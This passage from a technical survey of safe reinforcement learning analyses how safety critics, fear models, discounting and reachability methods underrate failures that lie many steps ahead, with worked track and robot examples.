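How long 100 steps lasts depends on how often the agent acts. The simulated robot in the work of Ju and colleagues acts 50 times a second, so 100 steps would take it two seconds. If the earlier car, which travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop, starts braking 39 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle about 3.4 seconds later. That is 168 steps at 50 actions per second, well beyond both of Mani and colleagues' horizons, but only 34 steps at 10 actions per second, which is within both. Mani and colleagues' reply that long tracks are not typical of agents with bodies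 is therefore harder to accept for agents that act many times a second.

Bins of different widths can extend the horizon without making the list longer. Bins of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps cover 124 steps with five numbers, and a sixth number can cover the runs with no recorded failure. The wider bins would be less precise about distant failures, but an agent rarely needs to know whether a failure is 90 or 100 steps away. Getting the data would be harder, since the runs must last long enough to contain the late failures.

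### Windows that open too late

Older methods divided recorded runs at a fixed number of steps before the failure. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) aimed to stop agents from repeating disasters they had already learned to avoid. These agents use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. As an agent gets better at avoiding disaster, examples of disaster disappear from its recent data, and the network forgets them.

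Their remedy is a separate *fear model* trained on its own set of examples. When a run ends in disaster, the last k states, where k is the *fear radius*, go into a danger store with the label 1, and all earlier states go into a safe store with the label 0. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store. The program then lowers the learning target for an action by λ times the predicted fear in the next state, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

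With a fear radius of 20, the last 20 track cells get the label 1 and the first 80 get the label 0, so the fear model learns from explicit examples that the early cells are safe. Lipton and colleagues noticed this kind of problem in their experiments. When the radius was too small, the model predicted danger only in states where disaster was already inevitable, and the method did not seem to help. It worked better when the radius was large enough for the agent to encounter danger states at a safe distance and correct its policy.

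In principle, penalties near the end of the track can still lower the value of entering it, because the agent bootstraps its value estimate for each state from its estimate for the next. But an agent that reaches the penalised cells is already certain to fail, so it cannot learn from them without failing.

A larger radius can also weaken the guarantee on reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy visits danger states with probability at most ε, the fear penalty reduces the average reward by at most λε. They define a danger state by the smallest number of steps to a disaster, however unlikely that route is. With a radius above 100, every cell of the open road with the visible obstacle is a danger state, although only one run in 38,000 ends in a collision. If the agent has to use that road, ε is close to 1 and the bound is weak.

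*Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) uses graded danger labels. A state k steps before the end of a failed run gets the danger value γ^k if it lies within a *reverse horizon*, and 0 if it lies further back. With γ = 0.95 and a reverse horizon of 20, the value is 0.36 at 20 steps from failure and 0 at 21. This method has both faults, since the danger value shrinks with distance inside the horizon and is 0 beyond it.

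They defend the window with the video game Pong. While the ball is travelling towards the opponent, the agent's paddle movements don't matter as long as it gets into position before the ball returns. This is a fair account of Pong, where the chance to prevent a failure comes shortly before it, but on the track the only chance comes 101 steps before the failure. Moazami and Doerschuk tested their method only on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and failures also usually develop quickly.

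### Longer windows in practice

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) compares two window lengths. Its agent estimates the risk over the next m steps, assuming it will take the safest available action at each later step. This risk is L, the lowest achievable failure probability, limited to m steps. The agent can recognise unsafe states only within a few steps of its position, and m cannot exceed that range.

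In a version of Pacman, the agent had to eat two dots without being caught by a ghost. With m = 2 it failed in 77 of 311 episodes, and with m = 3 in 68 of 275. Mitta and colleagues trained only one agent for each setting. They stopped training once the overall success rate passed 75%, so both failure rates ended just under 25%. The agent with the longer window reached that target 36 episodes sooner, but its failure rate per episode was about the same.

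Mitta and colleagues offer two explanations. The extra step may have let the agent turn away before it entered a state from which danger was unavoidable. Or the longer window may have raised all the risk estimates, since the risk over three steps is never lower than the risk over two. In that case, a stricter limit on acceptable risk might have worked just as well.

Another of their experiments makes the second explanation plausible. Agents had to cross a slippery bridge, always with m = 2 and the same risk limit. Agents that started with accurate beliefs about slipping entered unsafe states an average of 14.4 times in 500 episodes, compared with 0.5 times for agents that started out overestimating the chance of slipping. Pessimism greatly reduced failures without any increase in foresight. To isolate the effect of foresight in Pacman, one would have to adjust the risk limits until both agents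 rejected the same share of actions.

Ju and colleagues trained critics with different horizons for a walking robot on flat ground, then tested them under stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise, and 50 steps tended to do worse. They attribute the worse results to noisier training, overfitting and excessive caution in unfamiliar conditions. Their list of settings gives the horizon as 5 steps, so it is unclear which value the main results used. The finding is still a serious argument for short horizons, but it concerns how hard distant failures are to learn and doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

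Their critic learns from yes-or-no labels for whether the robot fails within the horizon. The labels do not fade with distance, but the weight of an unsafe example in the loss shrinks by a factor of 0.95 for each step before the failure because, they say, labels are more reliable when the failure is close. The weighting does not change the best prediction in a state where every run fails within the horizon, because there are no safe examples to outweigh the unsafe ones. But if half the runs from a state fail after 25 steps and half stay safe, each unsafe example has a weight of 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28, so the weighting alone would reduce the estimated failure probability from 0.5 to 0.28/(0.28 + 1) ≈ 0.22.

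This repeats the second fault, counting a late failure as a less likely one. The safe runs from the same state already account for the possibility that a distant failure had a later cause. Ju and colleagues also draw 80% of each training batch from unsafe examples, which raises the critic's estimates, so its output would not be a plain probability even without this fault.

Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots that learns from a different fixed window. SafeFall treats the first two thirds of a run as safe and, in their setup, the last tenth of a second as unsafe. On flat ground, the critic warned of a failure 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. The critic also raised more false alarms, in about 7% of safe episodes on flat ground compared with 2% for SafeFall.

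Thirty steps is longer than both the 25-step horizon that worked best and the 5-step horizon in the list of settings. With either horizon, a robot 30 steps from a fall is labeled "safe" in the training data. If the critic in this comparison used one of them, it gave some of its earliest warnings in states labeled safe in its own training data.

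## What discounting does to a distant hazard

A safety critic has no horizon, because its recursion covers every future step. A failure 100 steps away therefore affects the estimate, but each step of delay multiplies that effect by γ. With γ well below 1, the effect at the first track cell may be too small to be useful.

### A certain failure d steps away

By the safety critic's recursion, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and γ times the expected risk one step later in any other state. In the last track cell it is γ · 1 = γ, and in the cell before that γ · γ = γ². A certain failure d steps away therefore has the value γ^d. If the delay varies from run to run, the critic's value is

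γ · p(1 | s) + γ² · p(2 | s) + γ³ · p(3 | s) + …

The eventual failure probability F is the same sum with every weight equal to 1.

| State | F | Critic, γ = 0.95 | Critic, γ = 0.99 | Critic, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First track cell | 1 | 0.0059 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Last track cell | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Ledge | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | 0.00999 |
| Machine with a 0.001 chance of breakdown per step | 1 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.50 |

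At γ = 0.95, a perfectly trained critic rates the first track cell as safer than the ledge, although an agent is 100 times more likely to fail from the track. The two ratings are equal when γ^100 = 0.01 · γ, which gives γ ≈ 0.9545. Below that value the ranking is wrong, and more training won't correct it because the critic already outputs exactly the values its recursion defines.

The critic can still be useful at the junction. Entering the track has the value γ^101 and staying on the main road has the value 0, so an agent that picks the action with the lowest risk stays on the main road at any γ above 0. Discounting becomes a problem when the system compares γ^101 with something else, such as an alarm threshold, a reward, or the critic's own error. At γ = 0.95, γ^101 is 0.0056, and most of those quantities will be larger.

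### How far ahead an alarm can sound

Many designs act only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε. For a certain failure, the alarm sounds when γ^d > ε, which means

d < ln ε / ln γ.

The right-hand side is the *warning distance*. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, it is 44.9, so the alarm first sounds 44 steps from failure, when the agent on the track would be in cell 57.

If the failure has probability p instead of 1, the condition becomes p · γ^d > ε, and the warning distance falls to ln(ε/p) / ln γ. With p = 0.5 and the same settings, the warning distance is 31 steps. If p is at most ε, the alarm never sounds.

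A designer can get a longer warning by lowering the threshold. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.005, the warning distance is 103 steps, enough to catch the turn at the junction. But the ledge has a value of 0.0095, so it now triggers the alarm too, as does any other action with more than about a 0.5% chance of immediate failure. An agent in a world with many small nearby risks would hardly be able to move. No threshold can allow the ledge and block the track while the critic wrongly gives the ledge a higher value.

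### The settings in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues discount risk with a separate factor from reward, γ_risk, and list the γ_risk and threshold they used for each task. The formula converts these settings into warning distances. The table gives the settings for the version whose recovery policy plans with a learned model of the environment. For the physical robot, it gives the settings for a version without such a model, the only one they ran.

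| Task | γ_risk | ε | Warning distance in whole steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Maze from camera images | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Surgical robot arm avoiding obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

Even the longest of these is less than a tenth of the track's length. At γ = 0.85, the first track cell has a value of about 0.00000009.

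Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both numbers to get the most successes per violation, and in most of their tests their method did much better on that measure than five earlier methods. The result supports Mani and colleagues' claim that long tracks are unusual for agents with bodies, at least on tasks where the agent can turn away from a wall at the last moment.

The training data may also have biased the critic towards short warnings. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In Navigation 1, 455 of the 8,000 recorded steps contained a violation, so if each run stopped at its first violation, the average run lasted about 18 steps. The same calculation for the maze gives fewer than nine steps. A critic can't learn about 100-step delays from runs this short.

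Pictures of the trained critic show that raising γ_risk makes it detect violations earlier, but raising it too far marks so much of the map as high risk that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart. The data may also explain this. If every recorded run heads straight for an obstacle, the undiscounted failure probability under that behaviour is 1 everywhere, and a correct undiscounted critic would rate every state the same. Any difference between states' ratings then comes from the discount, so the critic is in effect counting steps to failure.

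Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the recovery policy was already in control in 95% to 98% of violations in the block-lifting task, depending on the version. They call this encouraging because the critic had predicted the violation and the system could have asked a human for help. But they also note that their count attributes a violation to the recovery policy even when the critic raised the alarm too late. The warning distance in this task was four to six steps, so some of those alarms may have come too late for a human to help either. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had raised no alarm before them.

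### Safety values and the wrong sign

Control engineers often measure danger with a *safety value* instead of a probability. The method is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which finds the states from which a system cannot avoid failure even with the best possible control. The engineer defines a safety signal for each state. In the track example, let the signal be +1 in an unsafe state and −1 everywhere else. The safety value of a state is the worst signal the agent will ever meet if it chooses its actions as well as it can:

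V(s) = max{signal(s), the lowest V(s′) that any action can reach}.

A maximum doesn't shrink with distance. The value is +1 in every track cell and −1 on the main road, so a positive value correctly marks every state where failure is unavoidable.

Engineers traditionally compute these values on a grid of states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which has limited practical uses to six variables or fewer. Learned safety values have worked with far more, including one system with 112, but learning needs an update rule that converges to the correct values from any initial estimate.

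The undiscounted rule can keep a wrong starting estimate forever. Suppose the current estimate is 2 in every state. On the main road the rule gives max{−1, 2} = 2, so the estimate stays at 2, although the signal never exceeds 1. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that any such constant solves the equation, so the calculation has to start from the signal itself. The undiscounted recursion for L has the same weakness on the main road.

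Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, restate it with positive values for safety. With the signs reversed to match the example, and without chance or an opponent, it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · signal(s) + γ · max{signal(s), the lowest V(s′) that any action can reach}.

This is the *discounted safety Bellman equation*. With γ = 0.99, one update now changes a wrong estimate of 2 on the main road to −0.01 + 0.99 · 2 = 1.97, and further updates keep lowering it towards the correct value of −1.

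On the track, the unsafe state has the value 1. One step before it the value is −(1 − γ) + γ = 2γ − 1, and d steps before it the value is

V = 2γ^d − 1.

This value is positive only while γ^d is above one half. At γ = 0.99, that holds up to 68 steps from failure. At 69 steps the value is slightly negative, and in the first track cell it is −0.27. The first 32 cells therefore count as safe, even though every run from them fails. At γ = 0.95 the sign is right for only the last 13 steps before failure, and at γ = 0.999 for the last 692.

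For this signal, V is twice the safety critic's estimate minus 1, so a sign test on V is the same as an alarm on the critic with ε = 0.5. That threshold comes from the signal rather than from a decision about acceptable risk. If safe states have the signal −a and failure has +b, the value on the track is (a + b) · γ^d − a, which is positive only when γ^d > a/(a + b). At γ = 0.99, the warning distance drops from 68 steps when a = b = 1 to 9 when a = 1 and b = 0.1. Such an imbalance could easily occur with a signal such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which may be large in open space and barely past zero at contact.

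With a = 0, the value is γ^d, which is never negative. Ganai and colleagues define the signal this way, setting it to zero wherever there is no violation. This removes the sign error, but the designer still has to decide how small a positive value should count as danger.

The sign error can also occur in embodied agents. The car that starts braking one metre too late crashes 168 steps later if it acts 50 times a second. At γ = 0.99, the safety critic's value for this certain crash is 0.18, and the discounted safety equation, with the same signal as on the track, classifies the car as safe. At 10 actions a second, the crash is 34 steps away and the critic's value is 0.71, although the danger is the same. Setting γ = e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the time between actions and λ is a fixed rate per second, removes this dependence on how often the agent acts.

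### An operator that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, apply the discount differently. They multiply the signal itself by γ for each step of delay and then take the worst result. They build on a value that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021, and write the theory for reaching a target, with the avoidance version as its mirror image. In the notation of the track example, the update is

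V(s) = max{signal(s), γ · the lowest V(s′) that any action can reach}.

Discounting can't change a value's sign, because the discount factor γ is positive. One step before failure the value is max{−1, γ · 1} = γ, and d steps before failure it is γ^d, which is positive for every d.

The rule also converges to the same solution from any starting estimates. If two sets of estimates differ by at most D, only the second term inside the maximum can differ, because the signal is the same for both. Multiplying by γ reduces that difference to at most γD, and taking a maximum can't increase it. Each update therefore multiplies the bound on the difference by γ, so repeated updates bring both sets to the same solution. An update with this property is called a *contraction*.

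Discounting gives the correct sign but removes the margin on the safe side. On the main road the signal is −1 at every step, so the discounted signals are −1, −γ, −γ² and so on. They get worse further into the future, approaching 0, so a state that never fails has a value of exactly 0 rather than a clearly negative one. El-Hajj and colleagues define the set of states that reach the target with both a strict inequality and one that includes zero. Only the strict version works over an unlimited future, because the other would also include every state that never reaches the target.

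Akametalu and colleagues considered this form in 2018 and rejected it for a related reason. Discounting should make distant signals count for less, but shrinking a signal with the safe sign towards zero makes the distant future look worse than the present. They shifted the signal before discounting so that it never had the safe sign. With a ±1 signal, their version gives the same 2γ^d − 1 as the equation of Fisac and colleagues, including the sign error. They described their formulation as a way to approximate the set of doomed states, so an error at long range doesn't contradict their claims.

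Both forms contain the same information about the track, γ^d. The sign-preserving form moves the boundary between safe and unsafe from one half to zero, which is correct if the values are exact. But a doomed state and a safe one still differ by only γ^d, so a learned estimate has to be very accurate. At γ = 0.95, the first track cell has a value of 0.0059 and the main road has 0, so a network with errors of 0.01 could easily give the track a negative value and the road a positive one. At γ = 0.99, the gap is 0.37 and the same errors would do no harm, but the older equation would still give the wrong sign even without any error.

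El-Hajj and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems. In the first, a moving point had to reach a target. It could do so from every state, so there was no boundary to check between states from which it could succeed and states from which it couldn't. In the second, a car with constant speed and limited steering had to avoid a round obstacle. The boundary the network learned matched well with a reference calculation that used no discounting.

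The car experiment doesn't test distant hazards. The car moves at 1 metre per second. If the limits carry over from the first experiment, as the settings indicate, it can turn at up to 1 radian per second and the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 metres. A car heading straight for the centre can then still turn away at 0.62 metres from the edge. Any closer, and it can't avoid crashing within about 0.84 seconds, or between eight and nine updates of 0.1 seconds each. El-Hajj and colleagues report a discount factor of about 0.951 per update, though the rate and step length they list would give 0.905. With either value, the cumulative discount after nine updates is at least 0.4. After 100 updates, it would be 0.007 or 0.00005, respectively.

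They also say that their convergence proof doesn't cover the learned version, because fitting a neural network after every update may break the contraction. They leave open whether it does.

### One value for reward and safety

Rao and colleagues build the discounted safety equation into the value that the agent uses to choose its actions. With r for the reward, g for the signal and S for the safety value of the current policy, and with positive values of g and S now meaning safe, their *joint value* without disturbances is

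(1 − γ) · min{r, g} + γ · min{r + the best joint value one step later, S}.

The second minimum is there to stop the agent from offsetting danger with reward, since a low S limits the joint value however well the task is going. The agent learns S alongside the joint value, but faster, so that S keeps up with the changing policy.

S comes from a discounted equation, so it can have the wrong sign at long range. Rao and colleagues say that S identifies the safe set as γ approaches 1. They prove that learning in a finite world converges to the best safe policy if the safety signal is multiplied by a large enough number K. The proof also assumes that after every action that gives up the guarantee of staying safe, S is negative by some margin for at least one possible disturbance. Entering the track is such an action, but at γ = 0.99 its S is K · (1 − 2γ^101) = 0.28K, which is positive, so the theorem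 doesn't apply.

Discounting can lead an agent into certain failure even when K is as large as the formula from Rao and colleagues requires. Suppose the track pays a reward of 1 per step and the main road pays 0.25. The formula gives K = 101 as large enough, but at that value entering the track has a joint value of 27.2 and staying on the road has 25, so the agent enters the track, where failure is certain. With K = 200, entering has a value of −8.7 and the agent stays on the road. The larger K penalizes failure enough to overcome the discount. Rao and colleagues recommend setting K as high as is practical, but warn that very high values can make training unstable.

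In their experiments, an adversary disturbed simulated walking and balancing robots. Across 11 tasks, their agent's highest average cost was 0.03 per run, while some comparison methods had much higher costs. These results are strong evidence that the method works for falls and speed limits, but weaker evidence that it works for hazards like the track, because the tasks didn't include a known long delay between a decision and the failure it made unavoidable.

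### Reasons to discount anyway

The main technical reason for discounting is convergence. Without discounting, a wrong value can persist in a loop of states. Kolobov and colleagues' planner can check for such loops, but a neural network has no list of states to check.

A discount can also describe a real chance that the run ends. Suppose the run ends harmlessly with probability 1 − γ after each step. Its chance of continuing for 100 steps is γ^100, so the critic's estimate for the first track cell is the true probability of failure. Rao and colleagues interpret γ this way. At γ = 0.95 the average run would last 20 steps, and it would be reasonable to worry little about a failure 100 steps away.

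This argument supports a value of γ only if it matches how runs actually end. If every run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, an agent that enters the track at step 10 will fail with probability 1, and no discount below 1 gives the right answer. A step limit that exists only in training doesn't justify a discount either, because it won't end the run before the failure once the agent is in use.

Others may discount because they distrust distant predictions. Suppose the prediction that the agent will stay on the track has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. The chance that it holds for 100 steps is 0.37, the same as the critic's value at γ = 0.99. But that value is the true probability of failure only if no run fails after the prediction breaks down. If half of the runs where it breaks down still end in failure, the true probability is 0.37 + 0.63/2 = 0.68. Discounting always moves the estimate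 towards zero, when uncertainty should move it towards the usual rate of failure in such cases.

### Moving γ closer to 1

The obvious remedy is to raise γ. At γ = 0.999, the safety critic assigns the first track cell 0.90 and the discounted safety equation assigns it 0.81, so both values clearly indicate danger.

A higher γ makes learning slower in the worst case. Updates with discount γ are certain to reduce an initial error to a tenth only after ln 0.1 / ln γ rounds, which is 45 rounds at γ = 0.95, 230 at 0.99 and 2,302 at 0.999. The warning distance for ε = 0.1 has the same expression, so by this measure each extra step of warning requires one extra round of updates.

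*Annealing* speeds up convergence by starting training with a low γ and raising it gradually. Akametalu and colleagues note that a contraction converges from any starting point, and faster from a good one, so the values learned at γ = 0.95 can be the starting point for γ = 0.96. But the final γ determines the final values, so an agent that anneals from 0.9 to 0.99 ends up with the same sign error on the first 32 track cells as one that used 0.99 throughout.

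Errors also build up as γ rises. If each update is wrong by at most e, the estimates may settle as far as e/(1 − γ) from the truth. El-Hajj and colleagues use this reasoning for the error from dividing time into steps, and it holds for any error of a fixed maximum size. To separate the first track cell from the main road under the sign-preserving rule, the total error has to stay below half of γ^100. The largest error per update that is certain to be harmless is therefore

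e = γ^100 · (1 − γ)/2.

The error tolerance is 0.00015 at γ = 0.95, 0.0018 at 0.99 and 0.00045 at 0.999. For a failure d steps away, it is largest at γ = d/(d + 1), or about 0.990 for the track. Above that γ, the possible error grows faster than the gap it has to stay within. This is a worst case, since real errors partly cancel out, but it suggests that the highest possible γ isn't always best for a learned estimate.

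In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell proved that in a world with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every γ above a certain value below 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*. The order of fixed policies or states also changes only a limited number of times as γ approaches 1, then stays the same. The order of the track and the ledge settles at γ = 0.9545, so a designer can get the right order without setting γ to 1.

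Choosing a γ high enough to rank the track as more dangerous than the ledge requires knowing how long the delays are, which is usually what the designer is trying to learn. The threshold is 0.9954 for a track of 1,000 cells and 0.9995 for 10,000 cells, and no single γ below 1 works for every length. Even when the ranking is correct, the estimate can be too low to trigger an alarm. At γ = 0.96 the critic ranks the track as more dangerous than the ledge, but its estimate for the first cell is 0.017, which won't trigger an alarm set at 0.1.

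### Other remedies

Thananjeyan and colleagues use separate discount factors for reward and risk, which allows an agent to be short-sighted about reward without overlooking a distant failure. Suppose an agent discounts everything at 0.95, and failure carries a penalty of 100. At the junction, the penalty at the end of the track counts for only 0.56, so an immediate reward of 1 for entering outweighs it. With a separate critic at γ_risk = 0.999, the estimated risk of entering is 0.90. Designers may still choose a low γ_risk, however, as the settings in Recovery RL show.

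Deliberately overestimating risk, as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' Conservative Safety Critics, doesn't necessarily fix the ranking. Adding 0.1 to every estimate at γ = 0.95 gives 0.106 for the first track cell, 0.110 for the ledge and 0.1 for the main road. An alarm set at 0.1 would now catch the track, but the ledge still ranks as more dangerous and the main road is right at the threshold. Multiplying every estimate by 20 also keeps the wrong order. Overestimation corrects the ranking only if it raises the track's estimate by more than the ledge's.

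That could happen where the agent has little experience of the track. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of their critic and use the higher estimate, which adds the most caution where the two estimates differ most. Once both copies have learned the track well, both estimates are 0.0059 and the added caution disappears.

It would be more direct to train two critics with different discount factors and compare them. If failure has probability p and always comes after d steps, the critics' values are p · 0.95^d and p · 0.99^d. Neither value alone can separate p from d, but their ratio depends only on d, and once d is known, either value gives p. For the first track cell, values of 0.0059 and 0.366 give d = 100 and p = 1. For the ledge, 0.0095 and 0.0099 give d = 1 and p = 0.01.

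The calculation is less reliable when delays vary. For the machine with a 0.001 chance of breakdown per step, it gives p = 0.13, although the machine is certain to break down eventually. With exact critics, the result can be too low but never above the true F. The calculation also depends on the smaller of the two values being accurate. If the critic with discount factor 0.95 returns 0.016 for the first track cell instead of 0.006, p falls from 1 to about 0.79, which is still far above the value for the ledge.

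## How slowly a distant failure reaches early states during learning

A safety critic with γ = 1 has the right target on the track, because its recursion gives every cell a risk of 1. But its estimates start at other values, often close to 0, and approach the target only as it trains on failures. The first cells of a long track can therefore look safe for most of training.

### One cell per failure

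Suppose a program keeps a table with an estimate for each cell of the track, all starting at 0. Each time the agent leaves a cell, the program moves that cell's estimate a tenth of the way towards its current estimate for the next cell. This fraction is the *learning rate*. The unsafe state counts as 1, and there is no discounting.

After the first failure, the last cell has an estimate of 0.1 and every other cell still has 0, because the last cell's estimate was 0 when the program updated the cell before it. The second failure raises the last cell's estimate to 0.19 and the previous cell's to 0.01. The third raises the estimate of the cell before that to 0.001. Each run extends the nonzero estimates back by one cell, and each cell's first nonzero estimate is a tenth of the first one in the cell after it.

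Write E(n, d) for the estimate d steps from failure after n failures. The update is

E(n, d) = 0.9 · E(n − 1, d) + 0.1 · E(n − 1, d − 1).

E(n, d) equals the chance of at least d successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 0.1, because that chance follows the same equation. Either the last trial doesn't succeed and the earlier ones gave at least d successes, or it succeeds and they gave at least d − 1. The average number of successes is n/10, so the estimate reaches one half after roughly 10d failures.

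| Failures so far | Last cell | 10 steps from failure | 50 steps from failure | First cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

After 500 failures, the first cell's estimate is still below one ten-billionth. An alarm set to sound when that estimate reaches 0.1 would not sound until about the 880th failure.

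If the program instead waits until the run ends and then moves every cell a tenth of the way towards the outcome, each estimate is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n failures, so all 100 cells pass one half at the seventh failure.

With a learning rate of 1, the one-step method would need only 100 failures, but each estimate would just copy the latest result. The ledge's estimated risk would be 1 after a slip and 0 after every other visit. At a learning rate of 0.1, updating the cells in reverse order, starting from the failure, only reduces the number of failures needed from 1,000 to about 900.

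Many programs store their experience and train on it repeatedly. They then need 1,000 passes over the stored track rather than 1,000 crashes, so a few real failures may be enough. The passes still take computation, and a program that picks stored steps at random will seldom pick steps from the track if the agent has seldom been there.

If entering the track gives an immediate reward, the agent's estimate of that reward is halfway to its true value after seven visits, but its estimate of the risk stays near zero for hundreds more. The policy keeps learning during those visits, so the agent may come to prefer the track long before its risk estimate gives it any reason to avoid it.

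### What whole runs cost

Learning from complete outcomes is called *Monte Carlo* learning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *λ-Reachability* that its targets are unbiased but have high variance, and that the program often can't compute them until the run is over. They consider the method impractical for complex robots that have to learn while operating.

Whole-run training has this variance because it ignores what different runs have in common. Suppose 100 cells all lead into one corridor, where the agent fails 30% of the time, and the agent has started from each cell 10 times. Whole-run training estimates each cell's risk from that cell's 10 outcomes, with a standard error of 0.14. Bootstrapping can use the corridor's estimate for every cell, and that estimate is based on all 1,000 outcomes, with a standard error of 0.014.

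Bootstrapping can also combine information from incomplete runs. Suppose one run goes from the first cell to cell 60 and stops there, while another starts in cell 50 and fails. These runs give whole-run training no information about the first 49 cells, because neither run goes from the first cell to the failure. With bootstrapping, the second run raises the estimates from cell 50 onwards, and updates along the first run's steps can carry the increase back to the first cell.

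Neither method can learn much without failures. If the policy enters the track on 2% of its visits to the junction, seven failures take 350 visits on average and 1,000 failures take 50,000. The junction's risk is harder to estimate than the track's because its outcomes vary. Seven failures in 350 visits give an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.0075. If the policy improves and enters the track only once in 10,000 visits, 350 visits will probably include no failures, which would make the estimate 0.

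### Looking ahead by a random number of steps

Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches for safety values, where a positive number means that the agent will enter an unsafe state. To update a state, their program first draws a look-ahead length n. The probability of drawing n = k is

(1 − λ) · λ^(k−1),

so the average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The program takes the worst safety signal that the recorded run contains over those n steps. With probability δⁿ, it also looks up its current estimate for the state n steps ahead and uses that if it is worse still. Otherwise it ignores the estimate. The result is the new target for the starting state.

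With λ = 0 the method always looks one step ahead, and as λ approaches 1 it approaches training on whole runs. The name refers to TD(λ), an older method that blends look-ahead lengths the same way for rewards but always includes the estimate at the end.

Ignoring that estimate some of the time makes the update a contraction, so the method converges. Two sets of estimates can give different targets only when the program uses the estimate, so each full round multiplies the largest difference between them by at most the average of δⁿ, which is

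(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ).

For λ = δ = 0.99 this factor is 0.497, so each round at least halves the error. With the discounted safety Bellman equation at γ = 0.99, each round is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the error.

The final values on the track can also be worked out. Take the same ±1 signal as before and a cell d steps from failure. The look-ahead covers the failure itself with probability λ^d. If it is shorter, it ends in a later cell, whose estimate may already carry the bad news. Adding up all the possibilities gives, for λ = δ,

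V = 2λ^d · (1 + (1 − λ)d) − 1.

For the first cell, with both parameters at 0.99, this is 2 · 0.366 · 2 − 1 = +0.46, so the model correctly marks the cell as doomed. The value stays positive up to 166 steps from failure. The table compares other values of λ, with δ fixed at 0.99.

| λ | Average look-ahead | Value of first cell | Warning distance in steps | Error left after one round, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
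| 0 | 1 | −0.27 | 68 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.26 | 69 | 98% |
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.10 | 89 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 100 | +0.46 | 166 | 50% |

Learning is also much faster at λ = 0.99 than with the undiscounted one-step method. With a learning rate of 0.1 and every cell starting at −1, the first cell's average estimate turns positive after 21 failures, compared with about 1,000 for the one-step method. Whole-run training takes seven.

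A very distant failure still barely affects the values of early states. On a track of 1,000 cells, the first cell would have a value of about −0.999, almost the same as a safe state. Chen and colleagues prove that the values approach the undiscounted ones as λ approaches 1 with δ fixed. They argue that this separates accuracy, which depends on λ, from stability, which depends on δ. But the separation is complete only in that limit. At λ = 0.99, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the warning distance on the track from 166 steps to 78.

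### Warning times on a humanoid robot

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They first trained a walking policy, then recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps each, with a random disturbance at the start of every episode. They used these recordings to train a network to estimate the safety value of the fixed policy. The network only predicted failures and wasn't used to prevent them. On flat and rough ground, a failure meant the robot's body had dropped too low or tilted more than 45 degrees. In another task, balls flew at the robot, and a hit also counted as a failure.

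Their main measure is *temporal recall*, the share of the possible warning time that the model provides. If a robot becomes unsafe at step 80 and the model first predicts this at step 20, the recall for that run is 60/80, or 75%. They also report a "false positive rate", counting a prediction of safety as positive. This rate is the share of states leading to failure that the model predicts are safe, and the table lists it as missed danger.

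| Method, in simulation | Recall, flat | Missed danger, flat | Recall, rough | Missed danger, rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 99.98% | 0.21% | 97.92% | 6.49% |
| λ = 0.95 | 99.97% | 0.38% | 96.43% | 9.23% |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.52% | 31.91% | 52.40% | 45.45% |
| λ = 0 | 26.39% | 47.42% | 21.97% | 60.17% |
| Discounted one-step | 22.05% | 49.31% | 21.94% | 59.68% |
| Whole runs | 99.99% | 0.09% | 99.35% | 2.71% |

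Neither measure penalises false alarms, so a model that labelled every state dangerous would have perfect recall and miss nothing. Chen and colleagues also report the average error of the predicted values, which would reveal such a model. On flat ground, this error was 0.09 for λ = 0.99 and 1.04 for the discounted one-step method.

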